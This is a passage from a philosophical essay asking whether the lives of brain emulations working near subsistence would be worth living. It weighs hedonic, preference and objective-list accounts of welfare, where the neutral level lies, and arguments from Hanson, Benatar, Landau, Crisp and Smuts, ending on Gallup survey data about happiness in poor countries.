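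W also depends on whether time is measured as the emulation experiences it or by the clock. At a thousand times human speed, the emulation's day takes about 86 seconds of clock time. Shulman and Bostrom think subjective time is the right measure of how much welfare a longer life contains, though the Global Priorities Institute treats the question as open. If the emulation always runs at one speed, the choice affects the size of W but not its sign. But if it works at a thousand times human speed and slows to a hundred times for leisure, measuring by the clock gives each subjective hour of leisure ten times the weight of an hour of work, and W becomes positive.

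It is also unclear what the scores measure. Parfit doubted that pleasures share any distinctive feeling. Quenching a thirst, reading a tragedy and knowing that one's child is happy don't feel alike, and he thought they are all pleasures because people want these experiences while having them. He called this view preference-hedonism. In support, he noted that people who have taken certain drugs report that their sensations are unchanged but they no longer mind them, and that we would call such drugs effective painkillers.

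Preference-hedonism implies that thinking in torment was the better state of mind for Sigmund Freud, who refused painkillers near the end of his life because he preferred it to being confusedly euphoric. If the emulation similarly prefers the strained concentration of its working hours to an easier state of mind, those hours should have positive scores. If it dislikes how they feel and values them only for what it gets done, they can keep their score of −1. The rest of this example assumes that it dislikes how they feel.

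Many people would reject the hedonic account even if the scores could be measured well. In Robert Nozick's thought experiment, a machine gives you whatever experiences you would most enjoy, such as writing a great novel, though you never actually write one. He thought it would be a mistake to plug in for life. *The Elements of Well-Being* gives a more ordinary example of a woman who fails in the central project of her life but never finds out, so her failure doesn't affect her pleasures and pains.

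An emulation in virtual surroundings is only partly like someone in Nozick's experience machine, because it does real work for real customers and its colleagues are people too. A hedonist can also explain why the machine repels us. People get more pleasure from activities they value for their own sake, so a hedonist would expect us to care about more than pleasure even if nothing else is good for us. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes quick dismissals of hedonism based on the machine as unsound.

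Another objection is that, on the simple hedonic sum, an oyster with a faint, steady pleasure would have a better life than any human if it lived long enough. Some people accept this conclusion. John Stuart Mill tried to avoid it by holding that some pleasures are better in kind than others, so that no amount of a lower pleasure could match a higher one. A forecaster who agrees with Mill cannot use the integral as it stands, and would have to ask what kinds of pleasure fill the emulation's six hours.

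### Which wishes count

Our emulation wants to live and is glad of its job, but whether it passes a test based on preferences depends on which preferences count.

The simplest version counts only what a person wants now. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an angry boy who holds a gun to his head and wants to pull the trigger to punish his mother for forbidding him to go to a nightclub. Pulling it would satisfy his strongest present desire, but nobody thinks it would make his life go as well as possible. So we need to consider what people want over their whole lives.

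Counting every wish would include too much. Suppose you meet a stranger with a fatal disease, hope he recovers and never hear of him again. If he does recover, it's hard to believe that your life has gone better. Parfit therefore considered what he called the Success Theory, which counts only wishes about one's own life. Even these wishes can be fulfilled or frustrated without the person knowing, and Parfit argued that this can happen after death. On that view, if a spur wants its analysis to be good enough to use, and a client uses it a week after the spur has ended, the spur's short life went better as a result. Heathwood, in *An Opinionated Guide to "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best"*, objects that the restriction excludes too much. A fan may care more about their team winning than about most events in their own life, and a win seems good for them.

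The next choice is between what Parfit calls summative theories, which add up particular wishes, and global theories, which ask what someone wants for their life as a whole. To argue against summative theories, he imagines that someone injects you with a drug, and from then on you wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. Neither the desire nor the injection is pleasant or painful, but the desire becomes very painful if you don't satisfy it within an hour. You have a permanent free supply of the drug. You would rather not be addicted, but this wish is much weaker than the morning desire.

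Suppose that each day the craving has a strength of 10 and your wish to be free of the addiction has a strength of 2. Satisfying the craving and frustrating the wish adds 10 − 2 = 8 to the total every day. A summative theory therefore implies that whoever injected you has benefited you greatly, and that the benefit keeps growing. Parfit finds this implausible. He also rejects the idea of ignoring any desire that a person would prefer not to have. People in great pain would prefer not to have the desire for it to stop, because they would then not be in pain. Ignoring that desire would imply that great pain cannot be bad for them. Parfit instead counts only the global preference, which is against becoming addicted.

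Heathwood thinks the example fails. It is hard to imagine someone who strongly wants an injection, knows they are getting it and still wants it while it happens, yet feels no pleasure. Parfit's own account of pleasure seems to rule this out. If the injections are pleasant, the "addiction" resembles a daily craving for coffee that one can always satisfy, and most people would not think that bad. Heathwood also finds it unclear which preferences are global, since each morning's injection is a part of life that one can consider as a whole.

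This reply weakens the example, but counting satisfied wishes can still mislead, especially when someone else can choose the wishes. Shulman and Bostrom point out that engineers could give a digital mind a preference that at least fourteen stars exist. The Success Theory would exclude that preference because it isn't about the mind's own life. But an engineer could as easily give the mind a strong wish to have been started on a Tuesday, and then start it on a Tuesday. This satisfied wish would add to the total for as long as the mind ran, without otherwise improving its life.

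For our emulation, the summative answer depends on how strong its wishes are, which nobody knows how to measure. Suppose that in every working hour it wants the unpleasant feeling to stop, and in every leisure hour it gets a pleasure that it wants. If each of these wishes has strength 1, they total −4 a day. But the emulation also wants to be living this life, and that wish is satisfied through all sixteen waking hours. If the strength of that wish is more than 0.25 an hour, the daily total is positive. On a global theory, we can ignore the hourly wishes and ask what the emulation thinks of its life overall, and its endorsement of the work counts heavily in favour of the life being worth living.

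That endorsement might depend on ignorance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an orphan who has lived in a monastery since early childhood. Offered work outside as a cook or gardener, he chooses to stay, but he has no conception of the alternatives and might have been better off leaving. An informed preference account is based instead on what people would want if they knew all the relevant facts, excluding facts about what is valuable. Our emulation passes this test if it would still endorse its life after learning what other work and other ways of spending its days would be like.

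A person can be fully informed and still want something that seems pointless. John Rawls imagined someone who knows all the alternatives and still wants to spend their life counting blades of grass. Heathwood and other defenders of preference accounts can accept that this is the best life for such a person, but anyone who rejects that conclusion needs a standard of value beyond the person's wishes.

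The answer can also depend on when we ask. Parfit imagines choosing between going to a party and staying at home to read *King Lear*. Whichever he chooses, he is glad afterwards. If being glad afterwards proved that a choice was better, each evening would be better than the other, which is impossible. Parfit instead compares how strongly he would favour each evening while living it. If he would be mildly glad of the party and very glad of the play, the play gives him the better evening. So someone who agrees to become an emulation and is later glad of it has not shown that they chose the better life, because they might have been even gladder if they had refused.

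### Comparing a life with no life

Even a complete ranking of possible lives does not show which are worth living. Economists often represent a person's preferences by a utility function, built from choices between gambles. As Shulman and Bostrom note, adding any constant to such a function, or multiplying it by any positive constant, does not change the choices it represents. The same life could therefore have a utility of 5 or −5, so the sign does not show whether it is worth living. To find the neutral level, we have to know where a life with no welfare, or no life at all, belongs in the ranking.

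Parfit's method for the two evenings does not help here, because it uses the preferences a person would have under each alternative, and under one of these the emulation never exists and so has no preferences. Someone who never exists has no satisfied or frustrated wishes, but this does not mean that their welfare is zero. Having no welfare level is different from having a level of zero, just as an empty room has no average age while a room of newborn babies has an average age of about zero.

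Another approach is to ask existing emulations whether they prefer their lives to never having lived. Nobody can answer for the emulations that engineers decided not to make, so a policy that relied on these answers would judge creation by preferences that exist only if it goes ahead. Heathwood describes a similar oddity when people judge alternative lives by their current wishes. The same life can then count as worse than their own if they turn it down and better if they take it up.

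We can avoid part of the difficulty by defining a life worth living as one that is better than a life with no welfare. We then have two lives to compare, the actual emulation's and that of something like an emulation that runs for the same time without feeling or wanting anything. On a summative account, the life with no welfare has a total of zero. On a global account, we can ask the actual emulation which of the two lives it prefers for itself. This definition still leaves open whether creating someone with a good life benefits them.

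The zero also depends on how much a satisfied wish is worth. Parfit scores satisfied wishes as positive and frustrated ones as negative. One could instead count a frustrated wish as negative and a satisfied one as zero. Then a person who got everything they wanted would end at zero, and everyone else would end below it. On this scoring, no emulation has a life worth living, however happy or successful it is. David Benatar (2006) similarly concluded that existence always has negative value overall for anyone who has welfare at all.

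### Friendship, knowledge and autonomy

Parfit suggests that an objective list might include knowledge, rational activity, developing one's abilities, being a good parent and appreciating true beauty. The bad things he mentions include deception, betrayal, manipulation and the loss of liberty or dignity. Many lists include friendship, and some include autonomy, which means living one's own life in an informed and reflective way.

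List theories often agree with informed preference theories about which lives are good, but give different reasons. A preference theorist thinks deception is bad for people because they don't want it, whereas a list theorist thinks people want to avoid deception because it is bad for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the list theorist's explanation as more natural. People who want to write a great novel usually think it would be worthwhile, and not just because it would satisfy their wish.

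Critics often call such lists elitist because they imply that something can be good for people who neither want nor enjoy it. Parfit suggested a compromise in which a good life combines the listed goods with enjoyment of them. On this view, knowledge and love would have little or no value for someone who took no pleasure in them, and neither would pleasure in worthless things. Critics also object that the lists rest on intuition, but defenders of hedonic and preference accounts also rely on intuition to explain why only pleasure or satisfied wishes should count.

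Our emulation may do quite well on these accounts. It exercises skill, and if its employer copied its whole team, it may work among close friends. But if it cannot refuse the work, it lacks much autonomy. Philosophers have no agreed way to weigh ten hours of skilled work among friends against a lack of freedom, and they have studied the bad items on the list much less than the good ones. These accounts therefore help describe this life but don't settle whether it falls above or below zero.

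### Pleasure that the emulation would reject

In the reverse case, an engineer alters the emulation so that all sixteen of its waking hours feel pleasant, at +1 each, whatever happens in them. Its daily total rises from −4 to +16, so on the hedonic account it has a life worth living. But if it had an hour to think with the pleasure switched off, it would reject this life, because it would feel just as good if its work were useless and its friends had gone.

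Shulman and Bostrom argue that boredom and tolerance limit how long humans can enjoy one thing, and that designers might loosen both limits in a digital mind.

An informed global preference account seems to imply that the altered life is bad for the emulation, but this depends on whether a rejection that never happens counts. The emulation feels too contented to reflect, so it has no actual wish for the pleasure to stop. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy holds that on a preference account only the satisfaction of actual desires can benefit someone. By the same reasoning, going against an objection the emulation never forms would not harm it. A preference theorist who thinks the altered life is bad therefore has to give weight to a hypothetical preference, and comes close to saying that the life is bad for some reason other than a frustrated preference.

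The problem is harder if the alteration also changes what the emulation would think on reflection. Heathwood describes an offer of a "Brand-New Life" with a new city, new friends and a new career, none of which appeals to you now. A drug will gradually make you want all of them and stop missing your old life, and more of your wishes will then be satisfied than if you had refused. Heathwood would refuse, but he still thinks the new life would be better for him, because a life should be judged by the wishes a person has while living it. He thinks it can be rational to refuse a better life. A forum post, *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments*, considers a similar pill and disagrees. If a person with a fulfilling life would refuse the pill out of attachment to particular people and goals, taking it could be worse for them, even though they would feel better and satisfy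 more wishes afterwards.

By the standards of Parfit's list, manipulation and the loss of some liberty make the altered emulation's life worse, though it may keep its friends and its skill. On his combined view, pleasure unconnected with anything worthwhile adds little or nothing, so most of the +16 no longer counts.

A hedonist rates the altered life twenty points a day higher than the original, but the emulation, thinking clearly, would prefer the original. Measuring its pleasure more accurately would not resolve this disagreement.

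### Rival places for the neutral level

People who agree on what welfare is can still put the neutral level in different places. On a hedonic account, the natural place is where pleasant and unpleasant experiences balance. Others put it where someone would only just choose to go on living, or only just choose to live the same life again. The Global Priorities Institute notes that it is hard to describe the neutral level without assuming a particular theory of welfare.

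The choice of neutral level can greatly change how many lives count as worth living. Suppose emulations like ours would choose to go on as long as their daily total stayed above −10, but would choose to repeat their lives only if it were above +5. Our emulation, at −4, wants to go on but would not repeat its life. In a population whose daily totals are spread evenly between −20 and +20, 75 per cent of lives are worth living if the neutral level is −10, where they would choose to go on, 50 per cent if it is 0, where good and bad experience balance, and 37.5 per cent if it is +5, where they would choose to repeat their lives.

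Smuts (2013), in *Five Tests for What Makes a Life Worth Living*, examines choices like these and finds most of them unreliable. One of them, whether to live one's life again, comes from Arthur Schopenhauer and Friedrich Nietzsche. Smuts objects that repetition may take away some of what made the life good. A poet with amnesia who writes the same great poem a hundred times achieves less the hundredth time than the first. A life that was only just worth living might therefore not be worth repeating. People who remembered their first life would find the second a different and maddening experience, and it is unclear why people who did not remember it should care whether the repetition happened. Operators could actually rerun an emulation from a saved file, but this objection would still apply to the emulation's answer about whether it would live its life again.

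Willingness to live some other life is no better a guide. Cicero has the elderly Cato say that he would refuse to return to infancy. Cato expected an afterlife, but a person could also refuse because they were tired or felt that one full life was enough. None of these reasons implies that their life was bad.

Smuts prefers a test in which a benevolent caretaker, who can see the whole of a life in advance, decides whether to let it begin. The decision comes at the right time, but the caretaker needs some standard for making it, so the test cannot replace an account of what makes a life good. Smuts also accepts a middle category of lives that are neither worth living nor worth avoiding, because the reasons on each side do not clearly favour either. The neutral level may then be a range, and our emulation at −4 could fall inside it.

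Smuts also means more by "worth" than welfare. In his view, a soldier who dies saving his comrades can make his life more worth living while making it worse for himself, and a supremely happy Hitler's life is not worth living. This broader meaning could easily confuse a debate about emulations. If our emulation's work cures a disease, its life might count as worth living in Smuts's sense, but Hanson's claim requires that the life be good for the emulation.

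### Going on and having been created

Whether a life is worth continuing depends only on the time ahead, but whether it was worth starting depends on the whole life. Smuts discusses a cancer survivor who is glad to be alive but thinks her suffering was so bad that it would have been better if she had never been born. These views are consistent. If her past totals −1,000 and her future will total +400, she has good reason to go on, even though her life as a whole totals −600. A life can also be worth starting but not worth continuing, as when several good decades end in an illness that makes further life bad.

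Projects can give the two questions different answers even on an emulation's first day. Suppose that both pleasure and success in one's projects contribute to welfare. An emulation starts with a project that matters to it a great deal, worth +500 if it finishes and −500 if it has to stop. Finishing takes 175 days at our emulation's daily total of −4, or −700. Its life therefore totals −200 if it finishes and −500 if it stops at once, so it is right to want to go on. But −200 is worse than a life with no welfare, so by that standard it would have been better not to create an emulation with that project and those days ahead of it.

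Benatar thinks that deciding whether to start a life requires a very different standard from deciding whether to continue one, though the philosopher David DeGrazia has questioned this. The example applies a single standard of welfare to both decisions. The answers differ because stopping the emulation would make its project fail, which couldn't happen if it were never created.

Fear of death is a less respectable reason for wanting to go on living. In David Hume's *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion*, the character Philo asks why miserable people do not kill themselves, and answers, "We are terrified, not bribed into continual existence." Smuts rejects Philo's general pessimism but accepts the point against using people's reluctance to die as a test of whether their lives are worth living. Someone might cling to a life that is bad on every account of welfare, just because dying frightens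 them. Conversely, a teenager might want to die after a two-week romance ends, even though her life is well worth living.

A human infant has no projects and no fear of death, so the question of whether to start a human life arises before those attachments exist. An emulation copied from an adult has them as soon as it starts running, because it remembers the original's plans, loves the same people and may fear death just as much. Even if it will live for only one unpleasant day, it can sincerely say at the beginning of that day that it wants to live.

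## Can anyone judge with confidence that a life is worth living?

Choosing an account of welfare settles what would make a life worth living, but someone still has to judge whether a particular life meets that standard. They judge with confidence if they have good grounds for a credence close to 1 or 0, say above 0.95 or below 0.05. Most of us feel able to judge our own lives this confidently, and a few other people's. Some philosophers doubt that we can do so even for our own lives, while Hanson does so for trillions of people who do not exist yet.

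### The authority of the person living the life

The usual case for confidence relies on people's own judgment of their lives. Nobody else can directly observe how their experiences feel or what they want, and nearly everyone who could end their life chooses to go on. If people are the best judges of their own lives, it seems presumptuous for anyone else to doubt that those lives are worth living.

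This argument came up in the discussion under Armstrong's 2012 post, when someone asked why he seemed to consider his own life worth living. The 56-year-old translator who could not weigh up the good and bad years answered that Armstrong was still alive, but was not sure this was enough evidence. Another participant defended the inference as "revealed preference", the economist's term for working out what people want from what they choose. Someone else replied that they knew several people who considered their own lives not worth living but stayed alive to make the world a better place.

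Choosing to go on is therefore weak evidence that a life is worth living, and fear of dying and the difference between continuing a life and starting one weaken it further. People have special access only to how they feel now. A 56-year-old who sleeps eight hours a night has been awake for about 330,000 hours, but can observe only the present one directly and must rely on memory for the rest.

The translator admitted to remembering bad things much better than good ones, especially embarrassing ones. Suppose the good things the translator remembers add up to 70 and the bad things to 90, which suggests a total of −20. If the translator remembers nine-tenths of the bad, the true figure for the bad is 100. The life is then good overall if the translator remembers less than seven-tenths of the good, and bad overall if they remember more. To correct for a biased memory, a person therefore needs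 to know the size of the bias as well as its direction.

Knowing best how each moment feels therefore doesn't make a person the authority on how their whole life felt. Their testimony is still the best single piece of evidence about that, and it may be enough when it is very one-sided. Someone who remembers fifty good days for every bad one doesn't need to know exactly how much they have forgotten.

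### Hanson's argument from ancestors

Hanson argued in that discussion that most humans in history lived close to subsistence, as most animals do, so anyone who thinks such lives are not worth living must think this of nearly all the lives there have ever been. He added that Armstrong, who presumably valued his own life, would then have to see people like himself as a rare exception, and might even be unsure whether his existence justified the suffering his ancestors went through to produce him.

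This is a good argument against someone who rejects emulated lives only because they are poor. It is weaker against someone who is unsure whether poor humans or poor emulations have lives worth living, because they can be consistent without being confident about either. For example, they could think there is a 0.7 probability that a medieval peasant's life was worth living, and the same probability that a poor emulation's life would be.

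Armstrong's reply that he would rather past lives had been better than more numerous doesn't imply that he would prefer these people never to have existed, so Hanson was wrong to infer this. Suppose we could choose between a hundred billion lives with a welfare of 1 each, ten billion with a welfare of 5 each, and no lives at all. Someone can prefer the ten billion to the hundred billion and still prefer the hundred billion to none. But someone who would choose no lives at all over the hundred billion could also have given Armstrong's reply.

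Another reply in the thread was that a moral theory need only be consistent about future choices. Nobody can now choose whether our ancestors existed, so we don't need a theory for judging whether our existence justifies their suffering. This is reasonable for ancestors but doesn't help with emulations, because creating them is a future choice. If an emulation would have the same welfare as a peasant, then to decide whether to create it, we need a theory for judging whether that level is good enough.

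One can also accept the conclusion that Hanson expected Armstrong to find embarrassing. The philosopher Simon Knutsson thinks it plausible that an empty world would be better than the present one, and cites Joseph Mendola, who calls the real world worse than nothing. Knutsson adds that this is probably easier to say of the past if we include animals.

The part about animals is the weaker half of Hanson's argument. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, reviews the reasons for pessimism about their lives. Many species produce far more young than can survive. If a pair has a thousand offspring and the population stays the same size, on average 998 of them die, often very early, without replacing their parents. Some writers conclude that most wild animals' lives are not worth living, though Mogensen finds the arguments far from conclusive.

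Even detailed knowledge of an animal's life may not settle whether that life is worth living. American farms produced nearly nine billion chickens for meat in 2007. Mogensen quotes one author who says that these chickens have the most wretched lives of all farm animals, and another who describes their blisters, burns and sores. Two agricultural economists, Norwood and Lusk, looked at the same industry and rejected the view that these lives are not worth living. They pointed out that the birds have plenty of food and water and that only about 5 per cent die before slaughter. The two sides disagree more about how to evaluate a chicken's life than about what happens in it.

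Hanson's argument is more persuasive about our human ancestors, because many of us find it hard to believe that most of them would have been better off with no welfare at all. But we find this hard to believe partly because they seem to have valued their lives, so the argument still depends on people's assessments of their own lives.

### Benatar's argument from biased self-assessment

The philosopher David Benatar thinks these assessments are much too favourable. *Benatar on the Badness of All Human Lives* (Landau, 2021) sets out and criticises his argument, which is roughly as follows.

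1. The main evidence that human lives are good is that people think their own lives are good.
2. People are too optimistic. They overestimate their chances of finding a well-paid job, for example, and underestimate their chances of dying in a car accident.
3. People adapt. Some research suggests that lottery winners and people who become paraplegic return to roughly their earlier level of happiness after about a year, so their reports do not track how good their circumstances are.
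4. People rate their lives by comparison with other people's, so they may overlook hardships that everyone shares.
5. Favourable assessments are therefore unreliable.
6. If we set them aside and look at what lives contain, we find more bad than good in even the best of them.

The first five steps cannot establish pessimism without the sixth. If a thermometer reads too high, we should lower our estimate of the temperature, but the room may still be warm.

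Landau's main objection to the fifth step is that people can be biased without being hopelessly unreliable. Psychologists who study these illusions usually describe them as mild, so someone who rates their life as excellent probably has a good one. This is a reasonable point, but psychologists can measure optimism about car accidents because they can count the accidents. They have no independent measure of how good a life is, and people who are mildly biased about accidents might be more biased about their own welfare.

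Adaptation misleads us about a person's welfare only if something besides feeling matters, such as what the person is able to do. On a hedonic account, a paraplegic person who feels as happy as before has lost no welfare and would be right to report no loss. Landau observes that many people do not adapt fully, and that much of the research measures how happy people feel rather than how they evaluate their lives.

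Landau also finds a tension between adaptation and comparison. Winning the lottery makes a person better off relative to others, so if people judged their lives purely by comparison, winners would keep rating theirs more highly instead of adapting. Both effects could be real if each is partial, but then people's assessments could still reflect how their lives are going. Landau thinks some adaptation is not enough to make these assessments worthless as evidence.

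His last reply to this part of the argument is that the research concerns only how people judge themselves. Even if I am wrong about my own life, I can look at a friend's health, work and relationships and judge that theirs is going well. Judging a friend avoids vanity about oneself, but it may not avoid the problem with comparison. If I overlook hardships everyone shares when I assess my own life, I will probably overlook them in my friend's too.

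For the sixth step, Benatar points out that there is chronic pain but no chronic pleasure, that injury takes an instant and healing takes months, and that nobody would accept an hour of the worst pain for an hour of the greatest pleasure. Everyone also puts up with daily hunger, thirst, tiredness and a full bladder. Landau accepts that bad things may have this advantage over good ones, but denies that it determines how much of each a life contains. He imagines a woman, Anna, with many powerful pleasures and only a few weak, brief pains. With 100 units of pleasure and 10 of pain, her life is still good even if pain counts five times as much per unit, since 100 − 50 = 50.

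Benatar also claims that people have more unfulfilled desires than fulfilled ones. Landau doubts this, since billions of people want to see their families, talk to friends and eat good meals, and do so. He also thinks counting desires is the wrong approach. Thomas Edison is said to have failed more than nine thousand times before he made an effective battery. If each failure frustrated a desire, he had thousands of frustrated desires and one satisfied one, yet the project seems to have made his life better. For the satisfied desire to outweigh the rest, the desire to succeed eventually must count for more than nine thousand times as much as the desire to succeed on a given attempt. Landau finds this natural, because Edison cared about the battery and each attempt was only a means to it.

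Benatar's remaining argument compares our lives with much better ones. We live for decades rather than centuries and know far less than everything. But our lives could also have been much worse. We could have lived for minutes and known as little as a worm. Landau adds that by this method Warren Buffett is poor, because he is closer to owning nothing than to owning everything on Earth.

These replies refute the claim that all human lives are bad, since a single good life would be enough to do so. But they support a narrower kind of confidence than Hanson needs. Landau's examples are people with close relationships, interesting work, good health and some financial security, who rarely suffer severe pain. He thinks some other lives are bad and some fall in between. DeGrazia (2010), in *Is it wrong to impose the harms of human life?*, also thinks Benatar distorts what hedonic and desire accounts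 imply about the quality of human lives.

Benatar has a separate argument that would make all this evidence unnecessary. He holds that the absence of pain is good even if nobody enjoys it, whereas the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody is deprived of it. On this view, avoiding pain is an advantage of never existing, but missing pleasure is not a disadvantage. Critics say that the amounts of pain and pleasure must matter, but Benatar insists in *Every Conceivable Harm* (2012) that coming into existence is a harm however much pleasure a life contains.

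Mogensen shows that this causes trouble when we compare two simple lives. One has a welfare of 1 in each of two periods and no suffering, and Benatar accepts that such a life is no worse than never existing. The other has a welfare of 5 in the first period and −1 in the second. It seems better than the first, because the extra pleasure more than makes up for the pain. If it is better, it can't be worse than never existing, even though it contains some pain. Draper (2023) likewise argues in *Benatar and Beyond* that Benatar's conclusion does not follow even if his asymmetry is real.

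*Pessimism and procreation* (2023) argues that creating people would often be permissible even if lives contained more bad than good, because we can often know that the people we create will approve of having been created. Their approval might be appropriate even though they are worse off. Such approval could justify creating an emulation, but it would not make the emulation's life worth living.

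### Living through every life

In 1946 the American philosopher C. I. Lewis suggested that we could compare the value of different lives by imagining that we had to live all of them, one after another. In *Would Extinction be so Bad?* (2021), Crisp uses the idea to ask whether the future is worth having. He imagines God offering you the chance to live through every painful and pleasant experience that will ever occur if life on Earth continues. Crisp says he wouldn't jump at the opportunity. He claims only that extinction might be good.

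Crisp and Hanson are answering different questions, so their answers need not conflict. Crisp had described a similar thought experiment in an earlier post, *Would the End of the World really be so Bad?*, and a commenter said that most beings probably have positive lives. Crisp replied that this might well be true, but that he was asking how to weigh those lives against the others. Suppose that one emulation in a million goes through an hour of extreme torture. A trillion emulations would then include a million such hours. Someone could refuse to live through the whole series and still believe that 99.9999 per cent of the lives in it were worth living.

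However, Crisp's reason for refusing does bear on single lives. He thinks it reasonable to hold that no amount of pleasure or any other good could outweigh an hour of torture by electric shock. On that view, a life of fifty happy years that includes one such hour is not worth living. Anyone who simply adds up pleasures and pains would probably call the same life very good.

In *Pessimism about the Future*, Crisp considers two objections, one of which concerns a series of hours that runs from the pain of a hangnail to the pain of torture, each slightly worse than the last. If enough pleasure can outweigh the hangnail but no amount can outweigh the torture, there seems to be a point at which slightly more pain makes an unlimited difference. Crisp answers that we know a man with no hair is bald and a man with a full head of hair is not, without knowing how many hairs mark the boundary. We may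 similarly know that torture is agonising and a hangnail is not.

The other objection divides the hour into 3,600 separate seconds and spreads them over an enormously long and happy life. It would seem absurd to choose death to avoid an occasional second of pain. A defender of Crisp's view can insist that the scattered seconds are as bad as the hour, and can also say that torture involves dread, humiliation and despair, which nobody can grasp by considering one second at a time. During the hour I might constantly fear the next ten minutes, which I could hardly do in an isolated second.

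We are badly placed to settle this disagreement. Most people have never experienced torture, and survivors often say that they can't convey it. Memory may not preserve it either. The writer Harriet Martineau, who suffered severe pain from a tumour, said that once the pain had passed she could remember only that it had happened. Her memory lost the feeling of the pain, while the translator's exaggerated embarrassments, so we cannot correct every life story in the same direction. Crisp also points out that people care more about future pain than past pain, so someone whose torture is over will probably rate their life more highly than someone whose torture is still to come, even if both lives contain the same amounts of torture and happiness.

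Crisp concludes only that pessimism about the future is as reasonable as optimism or suspending judgement. He allows that an experience might also be so good that no amount of suffering could outweigh it, though he finds this less plausible.

### What more evidence could settle

People who say they can't tell whether a life is worth living may have any of four problems. The translator's case can illustrate all four.

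| Source of doubt | How it could affect the translator | Whether more evidence would help |
|---|---|---|
| Missing facts about the life | Nobody recorded how most of those 56 years felt | Yes, if someone collects it at the time |
| Faulty memory and judgement | Embarrassing moments come to mind more easily than pleasant ones | Partly, by measuring the bias and correcting for it |
| Dispute over the standard | The translator wants to go on living but would not recommend the same life to anyone else | Only indirectly |
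| Vagueness in the standard | The good and bad may be so close that neither verdict is clearly right | No |

A complete diary of the translator's feelings would supply the missing facts on a hedonic account and remove much of the trouble with memory. Some trouble with judgement might remain, since the translator would still have to decide how many pleasant afternoons make up for a week of misery.

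A diary could not show whether welfare consists of pleasure, satisfied preferences or something else. But it could show that a particular life is good on every account we take seriously, in which case we could judge that life without settling the dispute. Landau chose his examples for this reason. The people in them have more pleasure than pain, achieve most of their important goals, and have many of the things that appear on lists of objective goods. Arguments about the accounts themselves might also reduce the disagreement, but philosophers have long had these arguments without resolving it.

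Vagueness would remain even if we knew everything about a life and agreed on what welfare is. A term is vague if it has borderline cases that no further investigation would decide. John Broome and other philosophers treat the neutral level as vague. Broome means the level at which adding a person makes the world neither better nor worse, but the level at which a life is neither good nor bad for the person living it could also be vague. For some lives, there would then be no fact to find about whether they are above or below that level.

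A commenter on Crisp's earlier post suggested that where we put the neutral level is simply a choice, and that anyone who dislikes the conclusion that extinction would be good can set it low enough to avoid that conclusion. But if we choose the level so that emulated lives come out above it, we learn nothing about those lives by finding that they do. Because the level is vague, we have some freedom in where to put it among borderline cases, but we can't put it below a life of continuous agony.

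### Lives far from neutral and lives near it

A natural compromise is that we can judge lives confidently when they are far from neutral but not when they are close to it. Let w be our estimate of a life's welfare and e the largest error we think the estimate could contain. Suppose the neutral level is a range from a to b. We can then be confident that the life is worth living if

w − e > b,

and that it is not if w + e < a. If the range runs from −2 to +2 and our estimate could be wrong by 3, a life is clearly good above +5 and clearly bad below −5. Better evidence might reduce e to zero, but lives between −2 and +2 would still be indeterminate. The ends of the range are presumably vague too, so these figures are more exact than the idea they illustrate.

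The compromise gives the right answer at the extremes. Anna's life is worth living, and the life of someone who experiences almost nothing but agony is not. We can see this without a scale, because there is so little bad in Anna's life and so little good in the other. The compromise also shows how large Benatar's biases would have to be to change the verdict. If Anna's estimated welfare is 50, an exaggeration of 10 leaves her well above zero.

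But a life can be far from neutral and still be hard to judge. Fifty happy years with an hour of torture might have very high welfare if we add up pleasure and pain, and very low welfare if nothing can outweigh the torture. The emulation that an engineer alters to enjoy everything has +16 a day on the hedonic account, but an informed preference account may count its life as bad. Both lives are far from neutral on each of the competing views. The compromise must therefore also require that a life be far from neutral, and on the same side of it, on every account we give serious weight. Fewer lives meet that condition, though Landau's examples probably do.

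Lives that are "barely worth living" are the hardest to judge, and Mogensen remarks that the idea is unclear. He describes one way to make it precise by separating higher goods, such as artistic creativity and understanding, from lower pleasures. On this definition, a life is barely worth living if it has no higher goods but a positive amount of lower pleasure, however large. A long, painless life of basking in the sun would qualify, and we might have little trouble judging it better than nothing.

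In the more usual sense, a life is barely worth living if its total welfare is just above zero. Any of the four doubts can then reverse or remove the verdict that it is worth living. Parfit's example is a life without suffering in which the only pleasures are muzak and potatoes. These pleasures are so slight that a small mistake about which feelings are neutral could mean the life's welfare is not above zero. A life can also be close to zero because it contains a lot of both good and bad. If the good totals 1,000 and the bad 990, the life has a welfare of +10. If the bad is really 2 per cent greater, the total is about −10. Nobody can compare joy with misery that precisely, even in their own life.

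## What studies of human lives show

A forecast of how emulated people would fare has to start with humans, because an emulation begins as a copy of a human and nobody has yet observed an emulated life. Researchers have asked well over a million people how their lives are going. Some surveys ask people to rate their lives as a whole, which suits a preference account of welfare fairly well. Others ask how people felt yesterday or feel at this moment, which comes closer to measuring welfare on a hedonic account. The two kinds of question often give different answers about the same people.

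### Hanson's argument that poor folks do smile

Hanson also relies on this sort of evidence. He made the argument in a blog post, "Poor Folks Do Smile", and restated it in *Lift Up Your Eyes* for readers who kept asking why trillions of emulations on near-subsistence wages did not horrify him. He says that poor lives usually contain plenty of joy and satisfaction, though less than rich ones, and that most lives in poor societies are well worth living. He also says that even in poor nations far more people call themselves "very happy" or "quite happy" than unhappy, and he names Nigeria, Mexico, Venezuela, El Salvador and Puerto Rico as the five happiest nations. Nigeria is by far the poorest of the five. The average Mexican or Puerto Rican lives far above subsistence, so the list is weak evidence about people who earn just enough to survive.

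He is right that poor people smile. The polling company Gallup asks people around the world whether they smiled or laughed a lot the previous day, and whether they felt enjoyment during a lot of that day. Spectrum News 13's *Global feelings of positivity return to prepandemic levels, Gallup says* (2024) reports that 73 per cent of people worldwide answered yes to each question. Jon Clifton, a managing partner at Gallup, reported similar results from an earlier round. Only seven countries, including Ukraine, Iraq and Syria, had fewer than half of respondents say they had smiled or laughed a lot.

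Gallup's *2019 Global Emotions Report* (2019) is based on interviews with more than 151,000 adults in over 140 countries. The worst results tend to come from places in turmoil. Syria set a record low for positive experiences during its civil war, when only 31 per cent of Syrians said they had felt much enjoyment the day before. Gallup also combines answers to its questions about worry, pain, sadness and similar experiences into an index from 0 to 100. *The Beatles told us money can’t buy you love*, an article about the 2018 results, gives scores of 30 for the world, 54 for Chad, and 50 for Niger and Sierra Leone. All three countries are very poor, but most of the countries with high scores were also going through some kind of upheaval, so these figures can't separate the effect of poverty from the effect of conflict.

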